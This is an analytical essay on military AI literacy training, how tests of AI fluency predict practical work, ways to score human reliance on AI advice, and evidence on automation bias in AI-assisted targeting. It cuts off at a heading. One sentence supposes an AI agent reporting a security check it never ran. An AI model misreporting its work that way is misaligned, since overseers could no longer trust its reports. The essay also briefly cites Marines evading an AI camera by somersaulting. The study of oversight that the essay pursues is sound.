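Forty-five minutes is enough to teach a few memorable things. Task & Purpose describes an experiment from a few years ago in which Marines got past an AI security camera by somersaulting, or by hiding behind a tree or under a cardboard box. A short film of this would be a memorable way to show that a detector can miss something obvious to a person, and that an enemy can exploit this.

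Operators need such knowledge however seriously they take their moral duties. Major General John Jarrard, then commander of the 4th Marine Division, said this year that as the Corps adds autonomous systems, it should remember that each Marine has "a well calibrated moral compass". He added that the Corps would not hand decisions to kill to an algorithm. But a commander with excellent morals could still approve a strike on the water tanker because he mistakes it for a launcher.

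### The duty to verify

The rules for GenAI.mil are stricter about checking outputs than the course's stated aim. In January, the Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) authorised all Marines, civilian staff and contractors with government equipment to use the platform immediately. It warns that the tools may give inaccurate, biased or incomplete information. Users must critically evaluate and verify any output before using it for official purposes, and they are accountable for whatever they produce with the tools. Marine Corps guidance on generative AI more bluntly tells users to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use".

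These rules cover safe use and make clear who is responsible, but they are less helpful about how to verify. The sergeant whose chatbot summarised forty reports could comply by checking every statement against the originals, but that might take the whole morning the chatbot was supposed to save him. If the summary has 30 statements and each takes three minutes to trace, checking them all would take an hour and a half, and he still might not notice if the chatbot had left out a report.

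In practice, he will probably check only some statements. A rule to verify everything doesn't help him choose which ones, and that choice takes skill. He might check every number, every claim that would change the route and anything that surprises him, then scan the reports for warnings missing from the summary. Someone could teach that method in half an hour using his section's own documents.

The Corps opened GenAI.mil to Marines in January and pointed them to self-help training on its website, but it did not order the compulsory course until May. A Marine can therefore use the platform for about eleven months before the course deadline, although the 2020 strategy had called for users to receive training at the same time as their tools.

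### Other training

Marines who want more training can take commercial courses in AI and data management through the Marine Corps' learning platform, though access varies by course, according to the service's *Available Artificial Intelligence and Data Management Training Solutions*. The Corps is also developing intermediate and advanced courses for fiscal year 2027, which began in October. Marine Corps University's policy encourages students and staff to use generative AI critically, responsibly and openly in their academic work.

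The Air Force's April 2026 talent plan aims for baseline AI literacy among all personnel, according to Military Times' *Air Force releases plan to recruit, retain AI professionals* (2026). People who hold or want AI-centred jobs must now prove that their skills meet a set model; previously, they only had to complete a course. Proof of skill is a better standard, but it may not apply to an imagery analyst who uses AI every day. Her job is intelligence, so the Air Force may require only baseline literacy.

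Air Force Materiel Command, which develops, buys and maintains equipment, also plans to build AI literacy across all roles. It will first spend about six months cataloguing its data, AI uses, skills and governance gaps, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. A presidential order in September told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official writing, so the command's documents use that term, even though it poorly suits a course about the technology's limits.

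Some of this training is meant to make people more willing to use AI. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. Comfort is useful when people reject a good tool, but it could do harm if they already accept its errors.

The Army example closest to oversight training is an older one, an advanced course for warrant officers at the Army's Military Intelligence Center of Excellence that Cruickshank described in 2023. Students got an overview of machine learning, saw what AI failures look like, and learned where they might encounter AI systems in intelligence work. They then had to find a problem in their own work that AI could address and plan a solution. The course therefore aimed at both adoption and safe use of AI in a particular job.

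Congress has added a narrower duty since 2020. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to include AI's particular security challenges in its annual cybersecurity training. Unlike the Marine course, this training reaches a great many people and is repeated every year. But it concerns protecting systems and data, which people can do well without being able to judge whether a label or summary is correct.

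The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, makes understanding one of five ethical principles for military AI. The understanding required depends on the person's role and the system, and may include the system's purpose, when not to use it, and how it can fail. This is a more useful standard for the analyst than general awareness, because knowing when not to use a system is close to knowing when to override it. Someone must still decide how she will show that she has met the standard.

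Japan's Ministry of Defense published its first basic policy on AI in July 2024. The policy covers seven areas of use, including target detection, command and control, and office work. It is mostly about adopting AI, which it treats as support for human judgment, and it requires human involvement.

| Programme or policy | Aim | Length | Check on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine basic course | Mainly adoption | About 45 minutes, once | Completion only |
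| Marine rules for GenAI.mil | Safe use | Self-help training with no set length | Users are accountable, but the rules set no check on their habits |
| Army warrant officer course (2023) | Both | Part of a longer course | None reported |
| Air Force baseline literacy | Mainly adoption | Not announced | None announced; proof of skill applies to AI-centred jobs |
| UK policy | Both | Depends on the role and system | A policy, not a course |
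| Japanese policy | Mainly adoption | No set length | A policy, not a course |

### A short course for everyone, or training for each system?

The best argument for a short universal course is that most users already have the tools, and waiting for a perfect course for each job would leave many of them with no training. For 100,000 people, a 45-minute course takes 75,000 working hours, or about 37 working years. A 40-hour course would take 4 million hours, or about 2,000 working years, not counting instructors' time.

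A short course also suits knowledge that is the same for everyone. Every Marine who uses GenAI.mil needs to know that controlled unclassified information is allowed on it, but classified or personally identifiable information is not. A common course also gives people the same vocabulary, so a clerk can tell her supervisor that a chatbot made something up without explaining how that is possible. Supervisors who have taken the course may be less likely to demand that their staff use AI for unsuitable work.

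The case for training by role and system is that errors are specific to both. The analyst has to know how a tanker looks from above at dusk and how her detector handles it. Cruickshank's Google Maps example illustrates the same point, and the 2020 strategy also called for training specific to each application. This training can also cover the unit's own rules, such as who can stop a report from going forward and how quickly.

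But system training can go out of date quickly. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires new frontier models to be adopted within 30 days of their release, according to War on the Rocks. If instructors need three months to write a course about one model's weaknesses, its successor could be in use for two months before the first class. Instructors could teach what changes slowly, such as how to identify a launcher and when to stop a strike, separately and cover the newest model's failures in a short briefing. Someone would first have to test the model on the kind of work the unit does.

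A sensible policy would use both kinds of training and give more of it to people whose errors could do more harm. For a clerk drafting memos, the short course and some practice at checking citations may be enough. An analyst whose labels can lead to a strike should have to show, on the system she uses, that she can reject its wrong labels without rejecting too many correct ones. A force that can't train and test every user this way could start with the people who help choose targets, who are far fewer than the users of GenAI.mil.

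## How is AI fluency measured, and do the tests predict performance?

Researchers measure AI literacy and fluency by asking people to rate themselves, testing what they know, or scoring how they perform a task with an AI system. Only the task shows whether someone catches a machine's mistakes. Self-ratings and knowledge tests are much cheaper to give to a million people, but they are useful for oversight only if their scores predict how people behave with a real system.

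Most available measures are questionnaires. Lintner's (2024) *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* found 16 scales, the oldest from 2021. Thirteen were self-ratings, the other three were tests with right and wrong answers, and none required using an AI system.

Lintner also checked how well researchers had tested the scales. Most scales had evidence that their questions belonged together. None had evidence on measurement error, which is how much a person's score varies by chance, so an instructor could not tell whether a two-point gain reflected learning or chance. Few had evidence that scores go up when people learn, which anyone using a scale to evaluate a course needs to know.

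### Self-ratings

*Meta AI literacy scale* (Koch, Carolus and colleagues, 2024) examines a questionnaire in which people rate themselves from 0 to 10 on 34 statements, including "I don't let AI influence me in my decisions." An analyst could honestly give herself a 10 on that statement if she rejects every label her software produces, or if she accepts its labels all day but believes she would have chosen the same ones.

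Self-ratings are also only weakly related to what people know. Koch and colleagues had 120 German-speaking adults rate themselves and then take a knowledge test that Hornberger and colleagues had developed for university students. The correlation was 0.21, which means that differences in knowledge accounted for only about 4% of the variation in self-ratings. In a separate sample of 149 people, nearly all British, self-ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with a positive attitude towards AI. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different samples, but they suggest that the questionnaire may measure enthusiasm more than knowledge. A course that mainly promotes AI, such as the Marine Corps course, could raise these scores just by making people more enthusiastic.

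*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined this result with those of two larger studies and found an average correlation of 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. The exact figure is uncertain because all three results came from one research programme and used versions of the same questionnaire, and because the largest study reported a correlation and a p-value that don't match its sample size.

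An independent study, however, also found only a weak link between self-rated and tested AI literacy. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers a self-rating and a multiple-choice test designed to cover the same areas. Correlations between the parts of the two measures ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. A group of 43 teachers rated themselves highly but scored lower on the test, while another 59 rated themselves low despite scoring near the average.

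Zhang and colleagues then looked separately at the 186 teachers who had studied AI literacy before and the 102 who had not. They found a group of 75 teachers who overestimated themselves, which they call mild overestimation, only among those who had studied it. They found a group with both low self-ratings and low scores only among those who had not. Because they measured each teacher only once, they can't say whether studying AI literacy made anyone overconfident. But if a course can raise confidence faster than competence, asking its graduates how competent they feel is a poor way to evaluate it.

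Questions about specific habits may work better than questions about general ability. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire by Lau and colleagues on whether people verify AI output, try to understand it and reflect on their use of it. People with higher scores used more ways of checking and judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool. The questionnaire is useful for research but less so for deciding who gets a job, because a sergeant who knows that his supervisor wants him to check everything can say that he does.

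### Knowledge tests

A knowledge test is harder to bluff. The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test, which Jin and colleagues describe in *GLAT* (2024), has 20 multiple-choice questions. In one, an AI tool has summarised a research paper and the student must choose what to do next. About 72% of the students in the trial chose the correct answer, which was to compare the summary with the paper. The sergeant who forwarded the false line about the bridge would probably have chosen it too, so a correct answer may not show that someone would check a summary in practice.

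Knowledge scores predict some kinds of performance. Jin and colleagues had 83 students with healthcare backgrounds interpret charts about nurses' teamwork, first alone and then, using new data, with a chatbot's help. Students who knew more about generative AI did better with the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for their unaided scores and general skill with charts. Self-rated skill with ChatGPT did not predict better results. The study is good evidence that knowledge helps people get value from a chatbot, but weaker evidence about oversight, because it scored students on six questions about the charts rather than on whether they caught the chatbot's mistakes. The researchers had also designed the chatbot to reduce mistakes by retrieving relevant information before answering.

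Tests of AI knowledge also become outdated quickly. In Hornberger's test, published in 2023, the correct answer to one question was that humans are better than AI at proving mathematical theorems. Another question was based on the idea that humans understand irony and AI does not. A student who knew what current systems can do would be marked wrong on both.

Markus and colleagues object in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) that the test's developers validated it only on students and did not show that scores match any outside measure of performance. Lintner found no evidence on whether the test detects learning. A training programme for the US Navy still chose it because it covered non-experts' understanding of AI comprehensively. The programme's results bear directly on whether such tests work for military trainees.

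### The Navy robotics course

*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports on a course that Carnegie Mellon University ran for people preparing to operate and maintain robots, a job the Navy calls robotics warfare specialist. The job involves working with AI systems but not developing them.

Two groups of 13 trainees took the course, one in the summer of 2024 and the other in March 2025. They were not all sailors. In the first group, five came from the Navy and eight from local community colleges. Most of the six-week course was about robotics, but it included six modules on using AI:

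- what AI can and cannot do
- the role and quality of data
- limitations, bias, evaluation and troubleshooting
- hardware requirements
- computer vision
- ethics, the limits of data and the fairness of models

Bogart and colleagues had planned two more modules, one on language models and one on decision support and uncertainty, but left them out because they were less relevant to robotics. The omission of the decision support module is unfortunate for oversight, because its topic comes closest to the problem of an operator deciding whether to follow advice.

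In each module, trainees took a short quiz, worked through a project in a simulated environment and took the same quiz again. The first group answered one question per module and the second group answered five. Quiz scores rose clearly, with p=0.0002 in the second group. If the modules had no effect, a change at least this large would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 tries. Some of the rise may come from trainees remembering the questions.

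The trainees also took a general AI literacy test before and after the course. The first group took Hornberger's test, minus one question that was awkward to put online. Scores did not rise significantly (p=0.165). It is unclear how many people this result covers. Bogart and colleagues write that only 3 of the 13 took the final test after a scheduling mishap, but their study timetable lists 12.

They then revised the test for the second group, dropping 17 questions they considered esoteric, outdated or off topic and adding 13 on missing skills, such as evaluating AI output and matching tools to tasks. In one question on the revised test, trainees have to pick out the false statement about generative AI from four options, and the false one is that it has a deep understanding of what it generates. Scores on the revised test did not rise significantly either (p=0.28). Trainees did significantly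 worse on data literacy questions after the course, perhaps because they had practised handling data without learning the terminology.

Bogart and colleagues excluded three questions from this analysis because the official answers were doubtful. One was about the output of "black box" AI, whose reasoning people can't inspect. The most common wrong answer was that the worst problem with such AI is that people may trust its decisions without question. Trainees did worse on this question after the modules, and some may have been marked wrong because they were worried about automation bias.

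The trainees may still have learned something general about AI, because a before-and-after comparison of 13 people can reliably detect only a large improvement. But an evaluator who looked only at the quizzes would have called the course a success, even though the literacy test showed no sign of learning. To choose between the two measures, it helps to know which scores correlate with good practical work.

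### Which scores predicted practical work?

The second course ended with a competition between the trainees and five early-career intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance specialists who had not taken the course. Four of the tasks were about AI.

In the photograph task, competitors took pictures with a phone that were suitable for training a ground robot to detect intruders, then organised and described them in a spreadsheet. They also answered open-ended questions about their reasoning and the difficulties they had. In the robot task, they drove a robot around an enclosed space for three minutes at a time, photographed objects such as footballs, labelled the pictures and used them to train a detection model.

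The fourth task was a multiple-choice test about naval scenarios. In one question, a model predicts landing-gear failures, but the engineers' reports used to check it often give only "mechanical issue" or "general maintenance" as the description. Competitors have to recognise that such vague labels will make it hard for the model to learn useful patterns. A question like this requires people to diagnose a problem, while most questions in the literacy tests required them only to remember or understand a fact.

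Bogart and colleagues scored the robot task by the F1 of the model that each person trained. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's reports that are right, with recall, the share of the real objects that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are 20 footballs and the model labels 16 objects as footballs, 12 of them correctly. Its precision is 12/16, or 0.75, its recall is 12/20, or 0.60, and its F1 is about 0.67. A model that labels everything as a football would have perfect recall but poor precision, so its F1 would be low. The competition score was "peak F1", the model's highest F1 at any confidence threshold for reporting an object.

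Ten people had complete data. The table gives the correlations between their test scores and their results on the practical tasks.

| Practical task | Revised literacy test | Module quizzes | Naval scenario test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Photograph task | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Robot task (peak F1) | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The scenario test predicted performance on the open-ended questions and the robot task better than the literacy test did, but it was worse at predicting performance on the photograph task. Bogart and colleagues write that the literacy test was the better predictor of the open-ended answers, but their figures of 0.24 and 0.70 show the reverse. Their statement would be true of the photograph task, so they probably named the wrong task.

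Bogart and colleagues conclude that the scenario test was the better measure of applied AI literacy, and propose using such tests in future. This is plausible, but ten people are far too few to establish it. With that sample size, a correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and one of 0.24 with anything from about −0.5 to 0.8. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. They describe the scenario test as significantly correlated with two of the tasks, but its correlation with the robot task was 0.61, just below that threshold.

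The scenario test and the open-ended questions also both reward people who can reason in words about AI problems, so the high correlation between them may partly reflect general reasoning ability. The scenario test had a correlation of 0.74 with the literacy test it is supposed to replace, so those two tests were measuring related things.

Trainees took the scenario test only after the course, so it can't show that they learned anything. A comparison with the five specialists might have helped, but Bogart and colleagues left the full competition results for another publication. They also don't know whether the scenario questions were useful because of the naval setting or because they required a harder kind of thinking. If the setting matters, each occupation needs its own questions, which makes testing more expensive. AI experts wrote the scenario questions without help from naval experts.

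None of the four tasks measured oversight directly. The competitors collected data, trained a model and explained their choices, but nobody scored whether they noticed a wrong label while using a detector on a mission. The scenario test might also predict that ability, but this would need to be tested.

### Scoring oversight itself

Researchers who study reliance on AI have developed more direct measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. This is the same idea as calibrated reliance. To score this ability, examiners need cases with known answers, including some where the AI is wrong, and a record of what people decided.

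Suppose operators must classify vehicles as missile launchers or water tankers, using an aid that is right in 80 of 100 cases. Because there are only two choices, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. The operators take the same kind of test before and after a course that warns them about automation bias. The results below are invented.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
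| Right advice followed | 72 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Right advice rejected | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 8 = 80% | 56 + 14 = 70% |

An instructor could truthfully report that the course halved the share of wrong advice that operators followed. But the operators now also reject three times as much right advice, and their mistakes have risen from 20 to 30 in 100 cases. The aid by itself would make 20, so the unit would now make fewer mistakes using the aid without the operators.

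The course has made these operators more suspicious, but hardly any better at telling good advice from bad. Psychologists separate the two with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Before the course, d′ is 1.28 − 0.25, or 1.03. After it, d′ is 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05. A course that taught operators how launchers differ from tankers, or which kinds of picture confuse the aid, should raise d′. A general warning may only make operators answer "no" more often.

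More suspicion could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice is worse than rejecting right advice. This course prevents 6 cases of following wrong advice and causes 16 extra cases of rejecting right advice, so it does more good than harm only if the first mistake is, on average, more than about 2.7 times as bad as the second. The effect on accuracy also depends on how often the aid is right. If the aid were right only half the time and the operators kept the same habits, their accuracy would rise from 65% before the course to 70% after it. With those habits, the course raises accuracy only when the aid is right less than 60% of the time.

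Anyone judging a course therefore needs both error rates and the final accuracy, measured with an aid about as good as the one the operators will use. A fall in over-reliance alone does not show that oversight has improved.

### Agreement is not always reliance

An analyst may agree with her software because she trusts it, or because she looked at the picture and reached the same conclusion. One way to separate the two is to ask for her answer before showing her the software's, and then let her change it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses this method. It focuses on cases where the person and the system disagree at first, and calculates how often people switch when the system is right and how often they keep their own answer when they are right.

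For example, suppose the analyst identifies 70 of 100 vehicles correctly by herself and the software identifies 80. They disagree on 30 vehicles, and the software is right about 20 of them and she is right about 10. If she switches to the software's answer in 15 of the 20 and keeps her own in 6 of the 10, her scores are 75% and 60%. With the 60 vehicles that both got right, she finishes with 81 correct answers, one more than the software. Her overall rate of agreement with the software would not show where she gained or lost correct answers.

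When the answer is a number, researchers can measure reliance using "weight of advice", which is how far someone moves from their own estimate towards the system's, as a proportion of the difference between the two. If an analyst counts 40 vehicles in a convoy, then sees that the software counted 60 and reports 55, she has raised her estimate by 15 out of a difference of 20, so the weight is 0.75. This shows how much she relied on the software, but not whether she was right to do so.

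Asking an analyst for her answer before the boxes appear on the screen could produce a score better than her usual performance. It makes her examine the whole picture, which she may not do at work, where the boxes are already there. Examiners could use this method to find out where she goes wrong, and a test on her normal screen to decide whether she is ready for the job.

They would also need many errors. If she follows 6 of 20 wrong labels in a test, her true rate could plausibly be anything from 12% to 54%. Software that is wrong 1% of the time would make only about 20 errors in 2,000 labels. Examiners can plant more, but people tend to check more carefully when an aid fails often, so a test with 20% errors may make her look more vigilant than she is when errors are rare. A unit could instead plant occasional errors in routine work over several months and remove them before anyone acts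 on them. Some should be missing boxes, because a test with only wrong labels can't reveal omission errors.

### Chatbots and agents

All these scores are based on the assumption that the operator accepts or rejects a single piece of advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that this assumption does not hold for language models. The sergeant's summary of forty reports may be mostly right. He might keep some sentences, rewrite some and ask the chatbot to expand on others, so there is no single moment at which he relies on the chatbot.

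Among other measures, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing people's drafts with their final versions, tracking whether they open the sources, and running controlled studies with planted errors. Comparing drafts could mislead on its own, since someone can rewrite a whole summary without checking any facts. A better test for the sergeant would be to plant a false line about a bridge in some summaries, then record whether he opens the engineers' report and whether the false line reaches the planners. Together, the two records would help show whether he lacks what Dakan and Feller call discernment or what they call diligence.

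Users of AI agents have to judge actions as well as answers. They must decide how much access to give an agent, notice when new information has made its plan unsafe, and check whether it did what it reported doing. Verí reviewed 24 studies and found no validated test of individuals that covers all these skills, although some tests cover some of them. There may therefore be no established test for the work of Army Cyber Command staff who review what agents do.

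Skill with one system might roughly predict skill with another. Neubauer and colleagues expect that performance with almost any digital technology, especially one that was advanced for its time, can indicate technological fluency. They add that future AI may require substantially different skills, so a high score on an older system would be a weak reason to put someone in charge of an AI agent.

Verí proposes assessing people in four layers: knowledge, verification, reliance and a realistic task from their own job. A high score in one layer would not make up for failing another that the job requires. Nobody has yet shown that this would select better operators than a simpler test. However, someone who accepted an agent's report of a security check the agent never ran could not qualify to supervise agents just by doing well on a knowledge test.

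## Do soldiers trust machine advice too much or too little?

The 2023 Political Declaration asks states to train personnel partly to reduce the risk of automation bias, and much legal and ethical writing about targeting raises the same concern. In the few experiments with soldiers, however, participants have tended to hold AI advice to a stricter standard than human advice, or to ignore it. Officers' accounts of real targeting suggest instead that soldiers trust it too much. Trainers need to know which error occurs under which conditions, because a course that corrects the wrong one could make operators worse at their jobs.

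### Why critics expect a rubber stamp

Shereshevsky (2026) points out in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that legal and ethical scholars often assume people will defer to AI targeting recommendations until human judgment is little more than a formality. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* observes that the legal debate about verifying targets has focused on operators' time, knowledge and biases.

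Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the idea that decision-support systems merely assist people, because armies reportedly use them to identify, select and nominate targets. They argue that speed, cognitive bias and system error can distort human oversight. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* similarly warns that judgment may become a formality when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

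Critics also point to opacity and workload. Responsible Statecraft argues that officers approve AI-generated targets without being able to inspect the premises behind them, and that people can't verify targets fast enough to keep up with thousands of strikes. The first day of the Iran campaign had roughly 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds. Twenty officers dividing them and working all 24 hours would have had about 29 minutes for each target.

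*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes two psychological reasons to expect deference too. People save mental effort when they can, and a ready-made answer lets them. Deferring to a machine may also protect them from guilt, because they can share the blame with the system and with whoever decided to use it.

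*From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) recounts troubling evidence from Gaza. In an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, six Israeli intelligence officers said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Sources also described an internal assessment that about one identification in ten was wrong, which would mean Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people if both figures are right.

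The Israeli military disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that being listed in it does not by itself make someone a lawful target. An intelligence official cited by the NZ Herald says an officer must sign off on every recommendation, and the military says its tools have made targeting more accurate. But an officer could sign off after a 20-second check, so the requirement doesn't show how carefully officers reviewed the recommendations.

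Even if the testimony is accurate, it may not describe automation bias. The officer seems to have known that his check was worth very little. He may have approved targets quickly because his superiors had accepted the error rate and wanted the list cleared. In that case, he would have learned nothing new from a lesson on how AI fails.

### The Israeli experiments

In *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech studied 2,015 Israeli military personnel to test whether soldiers rubber-stamp machine advice. They ran two experiments with a replica of a real targeting aid's interface and functions, according to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

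*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa research plan, has participants assess target intelligence from either AI or human analysts in simulated decisions. If AI advice influenced people more than human advice did, the participants who received it should have approved more strikes.

Participants were more willing to approve strikes based on reports from human intelligence officers than on reports from the system, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias. Neither his essay nor the abstract gives the size of the gap, which matters for training. A gap of two percentage points would hardly justify a course, while a gap of thirty would mean that the source of a report often determines whether a strike goes ahead.

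The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the abstract, this was due to "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the grounds for a recommendation and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Participants were more reluctant to approve recommendations they couldn't inspect, whereas critics expect officers to approve them.

According to a reader's comment at Schneier on Security, both of the paper's experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the second added three points of source data to the strike scenarios. If only the second experiment included this data, its effect is less certain than the effect of whether the advice came from AI or a human, because the people in the two experiments may have differed in other ways. The same reader reports that technological literacy went with greater certainty about decisions,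 which is useful only when the decisions are right, and that men, conservatives and people with vengeful feelings towards the enemy approved more strikes.

The experiments compare responses to AI advice with responses to human advice, so they do not show whether either group trusted its advice too much or too little. Suppose 70 of 100 proposed strikes are justified. One group receives the proposals from human analysts and approves 90, while another receives the same proposals from software and approves 80. A researcher would correctly report aversion to AI in the second group. But that group approved at least 10 unjustified strikes, and the first approved at least 20. Both groups were too trusting, though the second may have done better.

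"Algorithm aversion" therefore has a weaker meaning here than rejecting advice that would have improved results. The Israeli experiments are good evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically defer to a machine because it is a machine, but much weaker evidence that soldiers get worse results by distrusting it.

### Australian cadets and unreliable labels

Experiments for the Australian Army come closer to testing judgment, because every scenario had a right answer. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues studied software that labels objects on a screen, much like the drone analyst's. Their 2023 pilot study suggested that labels had some influence on moral decisions. In 2024 they ran more tightly controlled choice experiments on trainee officers, with 54 in the first round and 27 in the second.

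Each cadet played the gunner of a remote weapon, covering colleagues from 500 metres away. In 12 clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared and produced an object, which was a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. The cadet could click a mouse to shoot or let the clip run out. The correct decision was to shoot anyone who produced a weapon and no one else. The researchers also varied the stranger's clothing or gender, and whether the screen showed a correct label, a wrong label or none.

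The labels made no statistically significant difference. After the first round, the researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for the second, but the labels again made no significant difference. In the clear footage, cadets decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with wrong labels. In the blurred footage, they did best with wrong labels (72.2%), followed by correct labels (69.4%) and no labels (66.7%), though that order is probably due to chance. The second round had only 27 cadets, so it could also have missed a moderate effect.

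The cadets needed help identifying the camera, which had an unusual shape. The researchers' model estimates that when someone in uniform held it in clear footage and the label was wrong, cadets decided correctly only 32% of the time, so about two in three would have shot a person holding a camera. The model's coefficients imply that a correct label would have raised the figure only to about 35%.

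Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that cadets hesitated to shoot. They cite a figure of 68.9%, which they interpret as how often cadets fired when they should have. But the figure fits their other results only if it is the share of shots that were justified, in which case a low figure would mean that cadets fired too readily.

Ignoring the labels was still reasonable. Wrong labels were as common as correct ones across the 24 clips, so the software was about as informative as a coin toss. Many cadets said they stopped trusting it after its first mistake. Distrusting an aid this poor is closer to calibrated reliance than to algorithm aversion, and it doesn't show how cadets would treat a good one. The researchers suggest that future experiments use an aid that is right 80% of the time.

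Dobos and colleagues offer another possible explanation, which is that the briefing before the experiment may have taught some cadets to disregard the labels altogether. In about ten minutes, it covered AI-assisted target recognition and its limits, and warned that labels could be wrong, so it was in effect a short AI literacy course. Every cadet got the warning, so nobody can tell how they would have behaved without it.

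### What officers say they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran a survey experiment that asked officers about their attitudes instead of giving them a task. The officers were at the Army and Naval War Colleges, where the United States educates many of its future generals and admirals (Lushenko, 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). He received nearly 100 usable responses and does not regard them as representative of the armed forces, as he explains in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*.

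Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war. Nine features varied at random:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- its purpose
- its precision
- its degree of autonomy
- the number of civilians killed
- the number of friendly troops saved
- its contribution to the mission
- how it was regulated
- which other countries used it

The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate the effect of each one separately.

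Greater precision raised officers' average trust, from 0.59 for moderately precise technology to 0.62 for substantially precise technology and 0.70 for the most precise. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) and protecting forces (0.66) than for strikes, and more when people kept some control over it or international rules governed it. One officer wanted a strike system to be more than 95% accurate if no human could be held accountable for it.

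A score of 0.59 corresponds to about 3.4 on the original scale, so even the least precise technology scored slightly above the midpoint. Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical of working alongside AI, but the pattern looks more like trust that depends on sensible conditions.

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission. If they would behave as they answered, a lesson on the consequences of false identifications would be more useful to them than to the senior officers.

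The survey answers may not reflect how officers would behave. Lushenko told respondents how precise each technology was and asked about it as a whole. The drone analyst has to decide about one label, and nobody can tell her how reliable the software is on this road at dusk. An officer could sincerely demand 95% accuracy in a survey and then accept whatever appears on his screen. The survey also took place more than two years before GenAI.mil opened, when far fewer service members had used such tools at work.

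### Why experiments and war may differ

Participants in an experiment can refuse a strike without consequences. A real officer may be on the tenth hour of a shift, with forty more targets waiting and a commander who wants a certain number by morning. These pressures make it easier to approve a target than to question it. Participants also know that researchers are watching them, as another reader objected at Schneier on Security. The same reader noted that *Black Box Warfare* itself mentions the reports of 20-second approvals. The Australian cadets complained of a lack of urgency, and their session was too short to tire them. Shereshevsky says his team's findings come from a single study with clear limitations.

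This is a strong objection to using the experiments to predict how often officers approve strikes in wartime. It is a weaker objection to the finding that people prefer human advice, because fatigue and quotas could make them approve human recommendations faster too. The testimony from Gaza describes wartime decisions but doesn't compare machine advice with human advice. Nobody knows how long the same officers, under the same pressure, would have spent on a target from a human analyst, so the twenty seconds may reflect haste more than trust in the software.

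Both kinds of evidence may be accurate. Soldiers seem warier of a machine's recommendation than a person's when they have time to think and many civilians are at risk. When they face a long queue, they may approve nearly everything, whatever they think of its source. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that complacency appears when tasks compete for attention is consistent with this. An officer might distrust a system in his first week and be complacent in his fourth, but no study has followed soldiers long enough to find out. Even the experiment with West Point cadets, discussed in the next section, uses a hypothetical mission.

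Aversion also protects civilians less than it seems to, because software can produce far more targets than human analysts can. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* reports that, according to a former Israeli military chief, the army produced 50 targets a year in Gaza before it used AI and 100 a day with it. If officers approved 90% of the analysts' targets but only 70% of the software's, they would still approve 70 targets a day from the software, compared with 45 a year from the analysts. Shereshevsky and his colleague Yuval Shany worry about this increase even when every target is lawful, because armies used to spare many lawful targets that they lacked the capacity to find or attack.

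### When a course in distrust does harm

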